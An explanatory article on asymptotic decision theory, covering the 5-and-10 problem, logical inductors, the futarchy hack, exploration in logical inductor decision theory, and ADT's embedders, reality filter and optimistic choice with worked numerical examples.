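# Asymptotic decision theory: choosing actions by testing models of how the agent fits into its environment

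## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about an action it will not take?

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a rule for choosing actions that researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began to develop in late 2016. Decision theory studies how to choose well, and the usual answer is to work out what each available action would lead to and then take the best one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this textbook case to a video game, where the player sits outside the game and the game turns button presses into results. ADT is for programs that are part of the world they act on and can reason about their own code as they would about anything else in that world. Such an agent may be able to work out what it is going to do. If it does, any question about what a different action would lead to is about something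 that will not happen, and perhaps something the agent can prove impossible.

According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 account of the theory, another rule came before ADT. Under that rule, the agent uses a kind of betting market in mathematical statements to answer such questions. The rule's failures explain much of what is unusual about ADT, and they appear even in a very easy decision.

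### The 5-and-10 problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons by proof, cares only about money, and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It takes the five, although it should take the ten.

The agent has its own source code and the source code of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

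Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". If S had a proof, the agent would find it with a long enough search and take the five. The first half of S would then be true because the five pays $5. The second half would also be true because the agent would not take the ten, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Searching longer doesn't help, because the error appears only once the search is long enough to find the proof.

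Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the ten by default and takes the five only if it finds a proof for doing so. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and acts on the first one it finds, takes the ten in this world because the proofs of the actual payoffs are very short. But if we replace the world with one that provably pays the same and is harder to compute, those proofs get longer while the spurious proofs barely do, so the agent can again find a spurious proof first and take the five.

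The 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), an older proposal whose formal versions search for proofs about their own actions. In the post's example, a malicious helper gives the agent a valid proof that some action is best. The agent checks the proof, finds no error and takes that action. Benson-Tilsen (2014) treated the problem formally under the name "spurious counterfactuals".

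Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A. This is zero divided by zero when A is an action the agent knows it will not take. A real machine may never be quite certain what it will do, since a cosmic ray could always damage a circuit, and the division is then well defined. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent, which nearly always takes the left-hand path and could go right only if radiation had scrambled it. It therefore expects going right to come with all the other consequences of being insane, and it goes left to avoid them. The conditional probability is useless here because it describes what happens when the agent malfunctions rather than what would happen if it chose to go right.

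### Prices for mathematical sentences

Another problem is that standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own code must already be certain of its own action. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while still working out whether they are true.

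A market trades a share in every mathematical sentence φ. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day t the market sets a price P_t(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of φ, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow deductive process publishes a few more theorems each day. The mathematical sentences can be about anything arithmetic can express, including the market's own prices and the outputs of long computations, such as an agent's choice.

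A trader is a program that looks at the price history each day and issues orders to buy and sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that some set of prices will clear the market. On any day, the trader's holdings have a range of possible values, namely those compatible with the theorems published by then. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values never drop below some fixed floor but rise without limit. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. The trader's loss would be limited before the proof was published, and afterwards it would gain 50 cents every day.

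A market meets the logical induction criterion if it cannot be exploited by any trader whose daily orders can be computed in polynomial time. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces one, though they call it impractical, and they derived many good properties from the criterion alone. The price of each sentence converges, and the price of a theorem converges to $1. If a fast procedure generates true statements that are very slow to prove, their prices get close to $1 well before the proofs arrive. Where there is no pattern that a trader could use, prices settle on frequencies, such as 10% for the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7. Each property is proved by showing that such a trader could exploit the market if the prices stayed wrong.

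For a quantity X, such as a payoff, the *market expectation* 𝔼_t(X) is the value that the prices on day t imply for X. If a payoff can only be 0.5 or 1, and the market prices these possibilities at 30 and 70 cents, the market expectation is 0.85. The conditional expectation 𝔼_t(X | φ) uses conditional prices instead, each of which is the price of the conjunction of a sentence with φ, divided by the price of φ. Two sequences of numbers x_t and y_t converge to each other, written x_t ≈ y_t, if the difference x_t − y_t goes to 0 as t grows. The sequences don't need to have limits themselves. For example, both could swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, as long as they swing together.

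### The futarchy hack

Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) turns such a market into a rule for choosing actions. The rule covers a series of agents and problems, in which agent number t faces problem number t and uses the market's prices on day t. The agent's action is A_t and its payoff is U_t. It takes the action a with the highest conditional expectation 𝔼_t(U_t | A_t = a). LIDT also includes occasional forced experiments, and the reason for them is easiest to see by first leaving them out.

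For the 5-and-10 problem, scale the payoffs so that U_t = A_t/10, which makes the five worth 0.5 and the ten worth 1. The rule becomes:

- take the 5 if 𝔼_t(U_t | A_t = 5) > 𝔼_t(U_t | A_t = 10);
- otherwise take the 10.

Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that, for some logical inductors, the agents in the series end up taking the five forever instead of the better option, the ten. He called this obstacle the unobservability of untaken actions.

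The reason is that a conditional bet, which is a combination of ordinary trades, neither gains nor loses money when its condition is false. Let ψ be "the agent takes the ten" and φ be "the payoff is 1", and suppose that a share of ψ costs 10 cents and a share of the joint sentence "φ and ψ" costs 2 cents. These prices put the probability of φ given ψ at 20%, when it should be 100%. A trader who knows this buys one share of the joint sentence for 2 cents and pays for it by selling a fifth of a share of ψ. If the agent takes the ten, the trader collects $1 and hands over 20 cents. If the agent takes the five, both sentences are false, so the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. As long as the agent keeps taking the five, the trader earns nothing for being right about the ten.

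Garrabrant then imagines a logical inductor in which one trader starts out with most of the money. Every day this trader spends its fortune on conditional bets that push the expectation for the five to about 0.5 and the expectation for the ten to about 0. The agent therefore takes the five. The payoff is 0.5, so the bets about the five were accurate and cost the trader nothing. The bets about the ten were very inaccurate, but they are cancelled because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader has its money back the next day and can repeat the scheme, while the other traders are too poor to shift the price. (This assumes that the market receives the values of A_t and U_t by the following day. If it takes longer, the scheme still works on a sparser series of days.) No trader makes unlimited profits, so the market satisfies the logical induction criterion throughout.

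Researchers in this area call the manoeuvre the *futarchy hack*. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for government by betting market. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, voters choose the goals in an election, and the market's estimates then determine which policies the government adopts. A rich enough opponent of a policy could bet heavily that it would end in disaster. The government would never try the policy, so the market would refund the stake, and the opponent could place the same bet at the next opportunity.

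A commenter on Garrabrant's post, William_S, asked roughly how much the problem depends on there being one very rich trader, and suggested adding well-funded traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that the detailed behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse, which is why people fall back on something like worst cases. He also argued that the extra traders would not solve the problem, because the manipulator loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten now and then, and it is not enough for the market to assign some probability to that. A market without a manipulator is not safe either. Its price for the ten might happen to be sensible, but no payout would keep it there.

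In the same discussion, Eisenstat made another point that limits what the example proves. In this version of the problem, the payoff follows from the action by one line of arithmetic, so a proof of "if A_t = 10, then U_t = 1" is easy to find. Suppose the market must give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved, and must obey propositional logic every day. (The basic criterion demands such consistency only in the limit.) The sentence "the agent takes the ten and gets less than 1" then has price 0. So the conditional expectation for taking the ten is exactly 1 whenever that action has a positive price, and traders cannot lower it, however much money they have. Eisenstat therefore read the example as an illustration. The problems that motivate LIDT are those in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from cases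 instead, but there are no cases for an action that no agent in the series ever takes.

### Exploration and its price

The obvious remedy is to create some. Fix a small number ε, say 1%, and put two clauses ahead of the comparison:

- take the 5 if P_t(A_t = 5) < ε;
- take the 10 if P_t(A_t = 10) < ε;
- otherwise compare the conditional expectations as before.

The first two clauses are *exploration steps*. Whenever the market becomes too sure that the agent will avoid some action, the agent takes it.

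The rich trader's scheme eventually fails against this agent. While the manipulated expectations favour the five, the agent takes the ten exactly when the price of "the agent takes the ten" is below ε. The price can't stay below ε, because traders could then buy shares that were certain to pay out for a cent, and it can't stay above ε, because they could then sell shares that were certain to be worthless. So it hovers around ε, and the agent takes the ten on about 1% of days, which no efficient trader can pick out in advance. (Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar paradoxical sentence, which is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents.) On those days the conditional bets are settled. The ten yields 1, but the manipulator had bet on a value near 0, so it loses some of its fortune each time. Eventually the better-informed traders set the price, and the agent takes the ten on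 all but about a fraction ε of days.

Exploration must be unpredictable to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if the agent could tell it was not about to explore, it could treat ordinary days as a separate case to which the lessons of exploration do not apply, and the old errors could survive there. Even with unpredictable exploration, conditional estimates are least reliable for rare actions. In the 2018 post *Musings on Exploration*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor explains that conditioning divides by the probability of the action, which magnifies any error. A one-cent mistake in a joint price moves the conditional probability by 2 percentage points if the action has probability 50%, and by 20 points if it has probability 5%.

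Exploration is also dangerous. In a world with irreversible traps, an agent that explores forever will eventually fall into one. Diffractor gives launching a nuclear arsenal as one example of a bad experiment. LIDT cannot weigh that risk, since it scores each round separately and cannot represent a mistake that spoils all later rounds. One commenter objected that the agent learns mostly from the experiments of smaller, simpler agents earlier in the series, so any one agent runs only a small risk. Diffractor agreed about the learning but replied that the standard formulation still has exploration steps continuing forever, so the agent would not explore any less.

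For decision theory, the more serious problem is that the agent learns what happens when it *explores* into an action, which can differ from what happens when it chooses that action as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant is hired and then steals as an unplanned experiment, the theft may well be profitable, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. But the interviewer would not have hired an applicant with a settled habit of stealing. The Troll Bridge problem exploits this difference directly, with a troll that blows up a bridge precisely when the agent crosses it as an exploration step.

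Garrabrant gives a numerical version in which the payoff is U_t = (A_t + 100 × P_t(A_t = 5))/1000. The agent earns a little more for taking the ten than the five, but far more when the market assigns a high probability to its taking the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to its forecast of their choice, except that here the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. With ε still at 1%, an agent that nearly always takes the five ordinarily gets about 0.104. When it explores into the ten it gets 0.109, because the probability was already fixed. The ten therefore looks better, and the agent gradually switches to it. Once it nearly always takes the ten, its ordinary payoff is about 0.011, and exploring into the five yields only 0.006, so it doesn't switch back. It ends up with roughly a tenth of its original payoff, although all the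 conditional expectations it acted on were correct.

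## How does asymptotic decision theory choose an action?

An ADT agent holds a list of candidate models of its situation. Each model is a function that takes a choice as input and returns a payoff. To evaluate a different choice, the agent puts it into a model and estimates the output. It doesn't have to act on the choice first, whereas LIDT has to try every action now and then. Most of the algorithm deals with finding out which model fits the world.

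The version described here comes from *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which Diffractor published in September 2018. Diffractor is probably Alex Appel. Diffractor presented infra-Bayesianism, a later framework for decisions under uncertainty, on the AI Alignment Forum in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, and the podcast AXRP (2021) credits that framework to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

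### What the agent starts with

The models are called *embedders*. An embedder E is a sequence of functions, one for each turn t. The function E_t takes an action and a random string of bits, and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. The random bits stand for chance events such as the roll of a die, so each action has a distribution of possible payoffs. A computer must be able to approximate this distribution, but may take a very long time to do so. An embedder can be as simple as a table of payoffs, or it can contain another agent that reasons about the first agent's choice.

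The agent also has a finite list of strategies, which are simpler agents that it can imitate. A strategy is a program that reads the turn number and the market's current prices and outputs an action. "Always press the red button" is a strategy, and so is "press whichever button is more likely to light up according to the market's prices". A strategy can randomise by acting on a sentence that no trader can predict, which is also how LIDT's exploration steps work. Alternatively, the available actions can include consulting a random number generator in the environment.

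The third ingredient is a logical inductor with what Diffractor calls fast feedback. By turn t+1, the deductive process must publish an interval that contains U_t, the payoff the agent received on turn t. It publishes an interval because the exact number could have infinitely many digits, which would make it hard for traders to use.

Finally, the agent uses a sequence of tolerances δ_1, δ_2, δ_3, … that shrinks towards 0. The tolerance δ_t determines how large an error in an embedder the agent overlooks on turn t.

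### The three formulas

If the agent knew that E was the right model, it would only have to find the strategy that does best in E. The *argmax agent* for E does this:

am_E = the strategy a on the list with the highest 𝔼_t(E_t(a_t))

For each strategy, the argmax agent looks up the payoff that the market expects when the strategy's action a_t goes into E's slot. It then takes the action of the strategy with the highest expected payoff. It can copy a different strategy on each turn, though the notation am_E leaves out the t. Because the agent uses the market's estimate of what E would return, it doesn't have to run E, which could take far longer than the time available. The estimate improves as the market learns.

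Since the agent doesn't know which embedder is right, it gives each one a mark for accuracy. This is the *reality filter*:

R_t(E) = Ind(|𝔼_t(E_t(me_t)) − 𝔼_t(U_t)| < δ_t)

Here "me" is the source code of the entire ADT agent. A program can contain its own source code by a standard trick. The first expectation is the market's expected payoff when the agent's own action goes into E. The second is the market's expected value for the payoff the agent actually receives. E passes if the gap between the two is smaller than the tolerance. The agent can evaluate the filter without knowing its own action or simulating itself, because both expectations already account for the market's uncertainty about that action.

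Ind is a continuous indicator, so its value can be anywhere from 0 to 1 instead of just pass or fail. In the form usually used in work on logical inductors, R_t(E) is 1 minus gap/δ_t when the gap is below the tolerance δ_t, and 0 otherwise. An embedder with no gap gets 1, and one whose gap is half the tolerance gets 0.5.

The last formula combines the other two:

ADT_t = am_G, where G is the embedder on the list with the highest R_t(G) × 𝔼_t(G_t(am_G))

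The agent multiplies each embedder's accuracy mark by the payoff that the embedder's own argmax agent is expected to get in it. It then picks the embedder with the highest product and acts as the argmax agent for that embedder. Picking the embedder with the best attainable payoff among those that pass the accuracy test is called the *optimistic choice*.

The two factors involve different agents. The filter puts the ADT agent itself into the embedder to check whether the embedder is right about what the agent currently gets. The second factor puts in the argmax agent to measure how much the agent could get by optimising for that embedder, if the embedder is right.

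### One turn with numbers

The following example doesn't come from Diffractor. A machine has a red button and a blue button, and the strategies are "always red" and "always blue". The agent has two embedders, which differ only about the blue button.

| Embedder | Payoff for red | Payoff for blue |
|---|---|---|
| E (correct) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| F (mistaken) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Let the tolerance be 0.1. Suppose the market assigns a 95% chance that the agent will press red on this turn and a 5% chance that it will press blue, and that the market's expectation of the real payoff is accurate given those chances.

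1. The argmax agent for E presses red, for an expected 0.5. The argmax agent for F presses blue, for an expected 0.9.
2. The market expects a real payoff of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.49. With the agent itself in the slot, E gives the same figure, so there is no gap and E's mark is 1. F gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.52. Its gap is 0.03 and its mark is 0.7.
3. The product is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for E and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for F.
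4. The agent therefore acts as the argmax agent for F and presses blue. The machine pays 0.3.

F does well in the filter because the agent rarely presses blue, so F's error about blue barely affects the average. The error matters more if the market's probability of blue rises. At 10%, the expected real payoff is 0.48 and F's figure is 0.54. The gap of 0.06 lowers F's mark to 0.4 and its product to 0.36, so the agent presses red.

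The two products are equal when the market probability of blue is about 7.4%. Below that the agent presses blue, and above it the agent presses red. The price can't stay on either side for long, because traders could make money from it, just as they could from LIDT's exploration steps. So the price hovers near 7.4%, and the agent presses blue on roughly that share of turns. With a tolerance of 0.01, the share would be about 0.74%. The share of turns the agent wastes on blue shrinks to 0 as the tolerance does, whereas LIDT keeps exploring at a fixed rate ε.

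The example also shows that the filter never permanently excludes an embedder. It starts over on each turn using the current prices, and F fails whenever the agent is expected to act on it too often.

Accounts of ADT differ on whether this counts as exploration. The 2017 post *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* classifies the original version of ADT as an exploration-based approach, while Diffractor lists not needing exploration steps as one of the theory's good properties. In the example, the agent tries blue because an embedder it has not yet ruled out gives blue a high payoff, not because a rule requires it to try blue. It would never try a button that every embedder gave a low payoff.

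### Why the agent is optimistic

Accuracy alone does not determine which embedder the agent should use, because several embedders can be equally accurate about the payoff the agent currently gets but differ on what else it could get. If the agent acted on the most accurate embedder rather than the most favourable one, it might settle for a poor payoff because a pessimistic embedder happened to fit.

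Optimism protects against this when the correct embedder E is on the list and passes the filter. The agent then picks an embedder G only if G's product is at least as high as E's. Suppose the agent acts on G regularly enough for the market to predict it. Putting the agent into G's slot then amounts to putting in the argmax agent for G, so the filter compares the payoff that made G attractive with the payoff the agent really gets. If the agent gets less, G fails. G therefore passes only if the agent gets about as much as it could have got by optimising for E. This reasoning requires that the market can predict which embedder the agent will use, and attempts to prove that ADT performs well have run into difficulties where it can't.

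A pessimistic mistake does less harm. If a third embedder gave red 0.5 and blue only 0.1, it would be wrong about the machine, but its argmax agent would still press red, the right button.

Optimism is also why the list of embedders must be finite. Diffractor describes an infinite list of models of a single button. In the first model, the button always dispenses a reward. In the second, it delivers one electric shock and dispenses rewards after that. In the third, it delivers two shocks first, and so on. In reality, the button delivers a shock every time. However many shocks the agent has had, some model on the list fits all of them and predicts that the rewards start with the next press, so the agent presses the button forever. With a finite list, the shocks would eventually rule out every model that predicts a reward. One commenter suggested penalising complicated embedders, as some algorithms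 do when choosing among infinitely many slot machines.

### Does the correct embedder pass the filter?

All of this assumes that the correct embedder passes. Theorem 1 of the write-up supports that assumption. Suppose that the world generates the agent's payoff on each turn by running E_t on the agent's action with a fresh random string of bits. Then

𝔼_t(E_t(ADT_t)) ≈ 𝔼_t(U_t)

In other words, the gap for the embedder that generates reality shrinks to 0.

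This needs a proof because the market prices the two quantities separately. Suppose the agent's action wins with probability 0.6 and a win pays 1. The real payoff U_t is then 1 on some turns and 0 on others, while the embedder's value is 0.6 on every turn because it averages over all the random strings. The market might in principle repeatedly overprice one of these two quantities.

Diffractor shows that a trader using a strategy from *Logical Induction* could then make unlimited profits. Suppose that on infinitely many turns the market values E_t(ADT_t) at least ε higher than U_t, for example at 0.7 against 0.6. On these turns the trader sells a fraction of a share in the embedder's value and buys the same fraction in the real payoff. Once it has traded one full share of each, it starts a new batch. Trading in fractions lets the size of each order vary continuously with the prices, as the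 rules of the market require. It also spreads the trader's risk over many turns.

Each batch brings in at least ε at the start, or 10 cents in the example. Later the trader pays out on what it sold and collects on what it bought. These amounts can be far apart on a single turn, but over a long batch they nearly cancel, by the law of large numbers. With probability 1, after some finite time every batch's net payout is within ε/2 of zero. The trader skips the batches before that time, and each later one earns at least ε/2, or 5 cents here. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a lemma that turns an endless supply of such batches into a single trader that exploits the market. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the overpricing must stop. The reverse trade rules out underpricing in the same way.

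Fast feedback matters here because it tells the traders soon after each turn what the real payoff was.

Theorem 1 allows incorrect embedders to pass the filter too. An incorrect embedder can give the right payoff when the ADT agent is in the slot, but payoffs quite different from the correct embedder's when one of the simpler strategies is. The filter cannot distinguish the two embedders, and if the incorrect one gives a higher payoff, the optimistic choice favours it.

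The speed of convergence is also a problem. The theorem guarantees that the gap goes to 0, but the filter compares the gap with a tolerance that also goes to 0. If the gap were 1/√t and the tolerance 1/t, the correct embedder would fail on every turn after the first. The tolerance therefore has to shrink more slowly than the gap. According to Diffractor's follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), which also refines the filter, it is very hard to guarantee a rate. The gap might even shrink uncomputably slowly, in which case no program could generate a suitable sequence of tolerances. The agent takes the tolerances as an input, but nobody has shown how to choose them.

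### The original version

LIDT came in early 2016, very shortly after logical inductors, and ADT followed in late 2016, according to a commenter who helped invent ADT and who calls LIDT "logical EDT". The comment corrected Diffractor's 2018 write-up, which had originally put ADT first. Researchers set ADT aside for a while after its invention because they believed that two ADT agents would crash into each other in the game of chicken. Diffractor's write-up disputed this and restated the theory.

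According to the later post *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, the paper that introduced ADT used two algorithms, SADT and DDT. SADT takes a single embedder and a set of strategies, and imitates the strategy with the highest expectation in that embedder. DDT learns which embedder to give SADT by choosing optimistically among the embedders that could be equivalent to the real problem. In the 2018 version, the argmax agent replaces SADT, and the reality filter and the optimistic choice replace DDT.

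As Diffractor and the commenters describe it, the original paper claimed that its agent would do at least as well as any strategy on its list, but only under restrictive conditions:

- *Continuous embedders.* If the outputs of two agents become nearly the same, the payoffs that an embedder gives them must become nearly the same too. An embedder can therefore respond to what an agent does, but not to how the agent reached its decision.
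- *Convergent strategies.* Strategies in the original paper output probabilities for the different actions, and these must settle down to one fixed distribution in the limit.
- *Convergent payoffs.* When a convergent strategy goes into an embedder, the payoff must also settle down to a single value.
- *A soft argmax.* The agent does not simply copy the best-scoring strategy. It mixes the strategies that score close to the best, so that a small change in their scores changes the mixture only slightly. It mixes two equally good strategies half and half.

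Diffractor points out that these conditions exclude most games one could define, even predicting a sequence of bits. In that game, the agent guesses the next bit on each turn and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A good strategy guesses 0 on some turns and 1 on others, so its output never converges. "Always guess 1" is a convergent strategy, but its payoff keeps switching between 0 and 1 as the bits change. According to a comment on *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, ADT could only handle situations in which the best strategy makes the same move every time.

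According to another comment in that discussion, the payoff that must stay constant is the one expected at the time of the decision. On that reading, a sequence that the market couldn't predict at all would meet the condition, since "always guess 1" would have a steady expected payoff of 0.5. But no strategy would do better than chance on such a sequence. The conditions exclude the sequences an agent could learn from.

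The rule for choosing has no such difficulty when the agent is guessing bits. If the only strategies are "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", the market expectation for the second is the price of the sentence "the next bit is 1". An agent that picks the strategy with the higher expectation therefore guesses whichever bit is more likely according to market prices, and its guesses improve as the market learns the pattern. The original optimality theorem does not cover the bit game, although the method behind the theorem works well on it.

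The 2018 version drops all four conditions. It also has strategies output definite actions. Diffractor disliked the original arrangement because it assumes that an agent can randomise perfectly, whereas a real source of randomness is part of the environment and may be correlated with other things in it.

The two versions also differ in whether an embedder can contain a copy of the agent, a point that emerged in the discussion of the write-up. The original theorem is about the limit of the agent's behaviour as an accuracy parameter goes to 0, and a program may be unable to compute this limit. If so, an embedder, which has to be a program, cannot contain an exact copy of the agent that the theorem describes. The 2018 agent is an ordinary program, so an embedder can contain a copy of it, or a predictor that simulates it. The new version therefore applies to many more of the problems that decision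 theorists care about, but it came without a new optimality theorem. The proof of the old theorem relied on the continuity condition and also contained an error, which Diffractor discovered while rewriting the theory.

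## How does it take the ten without conditioning on taking it?

An ADT agent puts "take the ten" into an embedder and looks up the market's expected value for the output. It never has to estimate what it would earn given that it takes the ten, which is unreliable when the agent expects to take the five.

Let the five be worth 0.4 and the ten 0.8. The agent's strategies are "always take the five" and "always take the ten", and its list may include these embedders:

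| Embedder | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| E (correct) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| F (undervalues the ten) | 0.4 | 0 |
| G (overvalues the five) | 1 | 0.8 |

These numbers, and the calculations below that use them, are illustrations and don't come from the literature on ADT.

### What the market can work out

The value of the ten in E is 𝔼_t(E_t(10)), the market's expectation of what the function E_t returns on input 10. Calculating E_t(10) gives 0.8 whether or not the agent ever takes a ten-dollar bill, so the deductive process can publish the result without waiting for the agent to act.

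This defeats the rich trader in Garrabrant's example. Against LIDT, the trader got its stake back each time the agent took the five. Here, to push 𝔼_t(E_t(10)) towards 0, the trader would have to sell shares in the sentence "E_t(10) = 0.8" for very little, say 5 cents. Once the proof appears, the trader owes a dollar on each share, so it loses 95 cents a share whatever the agent did that day. If it keeps selling, it runs out of money and the expectation rises to 0.8.

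Asymptotic decision theory also avoids the trap for agents that reason by proof. Such an agent took the five because "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is logically true of any agent that doesn't take the ten. The sentence "E_t(10) = 0" has no such condition, and it is false whatever the agent does.

The market can value even an embedder that is too slow to run within a turn, because the statements "E_1(10) = 0.8", "E_2(10) = 0.8" and so on form a series of theorems that is easy to generate.

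In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Diffractor notes that conditional expectations can predict the agent's payoff more accurately than putting an action into an embedder does. But if the agent valued each embedder by a conditional expectation, a rich trader could again keep the agent from ever trying one of them, so Diffractor didn't simply replace the embedder's value with the conditional one.

But calculation only shows what an embedder returns. "E_t(10) = 0.8" and "F_t(10) = 0" are both theorems, and the market ends up giving both probabilities near 1. The agent still has to find out which function describes its situation.

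### An embedder that undervalues the ten

Suppose the list contains E and F, and the market puts a probability close to 1 on the agent taking the five. The expected real payoff is then 0.4. With the agent in the slot, both embedders also give 0.4, so both get the top score on the reality filter. They differ only in the payoff they give for taking the ten, which the agent isn't doing. F is much like the belief that trapped LIDT.

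The optimistic choice breaks the tie. The argmax agent for F takes the five, so F's product is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The argmax agent for E takes the ten, so E's product is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The ADT agent therefore acts on E, takes the ten and receives 0.8.

F then fails the filter. If the market gives the ten a probability of q, the expected real payoff is 0.4 + 0.4q and F's figure is 0.4 − 0.4q, a gap of 0.8q. With a tolerance of 0.06, F fails once q is above 7.5%. But the agent doesn't need F to fail, because F's product can never exceed 0.4, and E's product is higher than that whenever E's mark is above one half. Early on, the market may misprice E badly enough to push E's mark below one half, and the agent may then take the five. This eventually stops happening if the tolerance shrinks slowly enough for E to pass in the long run.

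An agent that weighed its hypotheses by probability might never take the ten. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail to find the best behaviour even if it gives some weight to each of a finite list of hypotheses. Here, an agent that gave F a weight of 95% and E a weight of 5% would value the ten at 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so it would take the five and receive 0.4. Both hypotheses predicted that payoff, so the weights would stay the same and the agent would take the five again next turn.

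Planning ahead can lead the agent to try the ten, but only if it starts with enough weight on E. If the agent values each turn's payoff at 90% of the previous turn's, trying the ten once is worthwhile only if the weight on E is above 1/11, or about 9%, so an agent that starts at 5% never tries it. Optimism doesn't require a minimum starting weight, only that E is on the list and passes the filter.

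### An embedder that overvalues the five

Now let the list contain E and G. G is right about the ten but gives 1 for the five, so the argmax agent for G takes the five. Let p be the market's probability that the ADT agent acts on G. If it doesn't act on G, it acts on E and takes the ten.

- The expected real payoff is 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 0.8 − 0.4p.
- With the agent in its slot, G gives 0.8 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 0.8 + 0.2p.
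- The gap is 0.6p.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the filter as pass or fail for now. G passes only when 0.6p is below the tolerance δ_t, or p is below δ_t/0.6. Whenever G passes, it beats E, because 1 is more than 0.8. So the agent takes the five when the market's probability of this, p, is below δ_t/0.6, and otherwise takes the ten.

The market's probability settles at the threshold, as it did in the blue button example. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares sentences that are true only when their own price is low to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner is hanged on a day when he doesn't expect it. The agent would act on G on about 10% of turns if δ_t were held at 0.06, and on about 1% if it were held at 0.006.

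The continuous filter lowers these rates. It gives G a mark of 1 − 0.6p/δ_t, and G beats E only if that is above 0.8. The threshold becomes δ_t/3, which gives 2% and 0.2%. With either filter, the rate is proportional to the tolerance.

The tolerance thus works as an exploration rate that shrinks to 0, although the algorithm has no exploration steps. Suppose δ_t = 1/√t and the filter is pass or fail. The agent then acts on G about 330 times in the first 10,000 turns and about 3,300 times in the first million, so the share of turns falls from 3.3% to 0.33%. (If the tolerance shrinks very fast, as 1/t² does, the market can overprice "the agent acts on G" on every turn without losing much money in total, and the agent may then try G less often or not at all.)

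*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes two standards for agents that must learn about an unknown environment. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent plays optimally in the limit and must eventually stop exploring. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to play optimally on average in the limit, so it may explore forever if it does so less and less often. With E and G on its list, the ADT agent behaves like the weak kind.

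The loss from acting on G also shrinks. Each time the agent takes the five, it loses 0.4 compared with taking the ten, so at p = δ_t/0.6 the average loss per turn is two thirds of δ_t. The average loss stays below δ_t for any single embedder that overvalues one inferior action and is otherwise right. Such an embedder can lead the agent to take the inferior action only if it values that action above what the best action really yields. Its error is therefore larger than the loss from taking the inferior action, and the filter keeps the error times p below δ_t.

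As with LIDT's forced exploration, a small average loss isn't enough if a single mistake can be fatal. An ADT agent risks such a mistake whenever some embedder assigns a high payoff to a disastrous action.

Sunehag and Hutter describe an optimistic agent for deterministic environments that would make this mistake only once. It acts on the most favourable hypothesis and permanently deletes any hypothesis that an observation contradicts, so it would take the five, receive 0.4 instead of 1, and delete G. Permanent deletion would be risky for ADT because the filter compares two market expectations. An early gap between them may mean only that the market hasn't yet learned to price an embedder, so the agent could delete the correct embedder.

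The calculation for G also assumed that G values the ten correctly. Suppose instead that G gives 1 for the five and 0.7 for the ten. It now overvalues the five and undervalues the ten, and the two errors can cancel. If the agent takes the five on one turn in seven, the expected real payoff is about 0.743, and G gives the same figure. G therefore passes however small the tolerance is.

If the market's probability for the five starts near 0, G fails and the agent keeps taking the ten. But the probability could also settle just above one in seven, and the agent would act on G whenever it dipped below that level. The agent would then lose about 0.057 per turn forever, even with the correct embedder on its list. The refined filter in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* checks each likely choice separately, so these errors no longer cancel out.

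### When the correct embedder is missing

If E is removed from the list, leaving only F, the argmax agent for F takes the five. F gives 0.4 for the five and the agent receives 0.4, so there is no gap on any turn. F therefore passes forever, and the agent never takes the ten. LIDT with ε = 1% would average about 0.796 here, because its forced experiments would show that the ten is worth 0.8. ADT can do without such experiments only when its list already contains the information they would provide.

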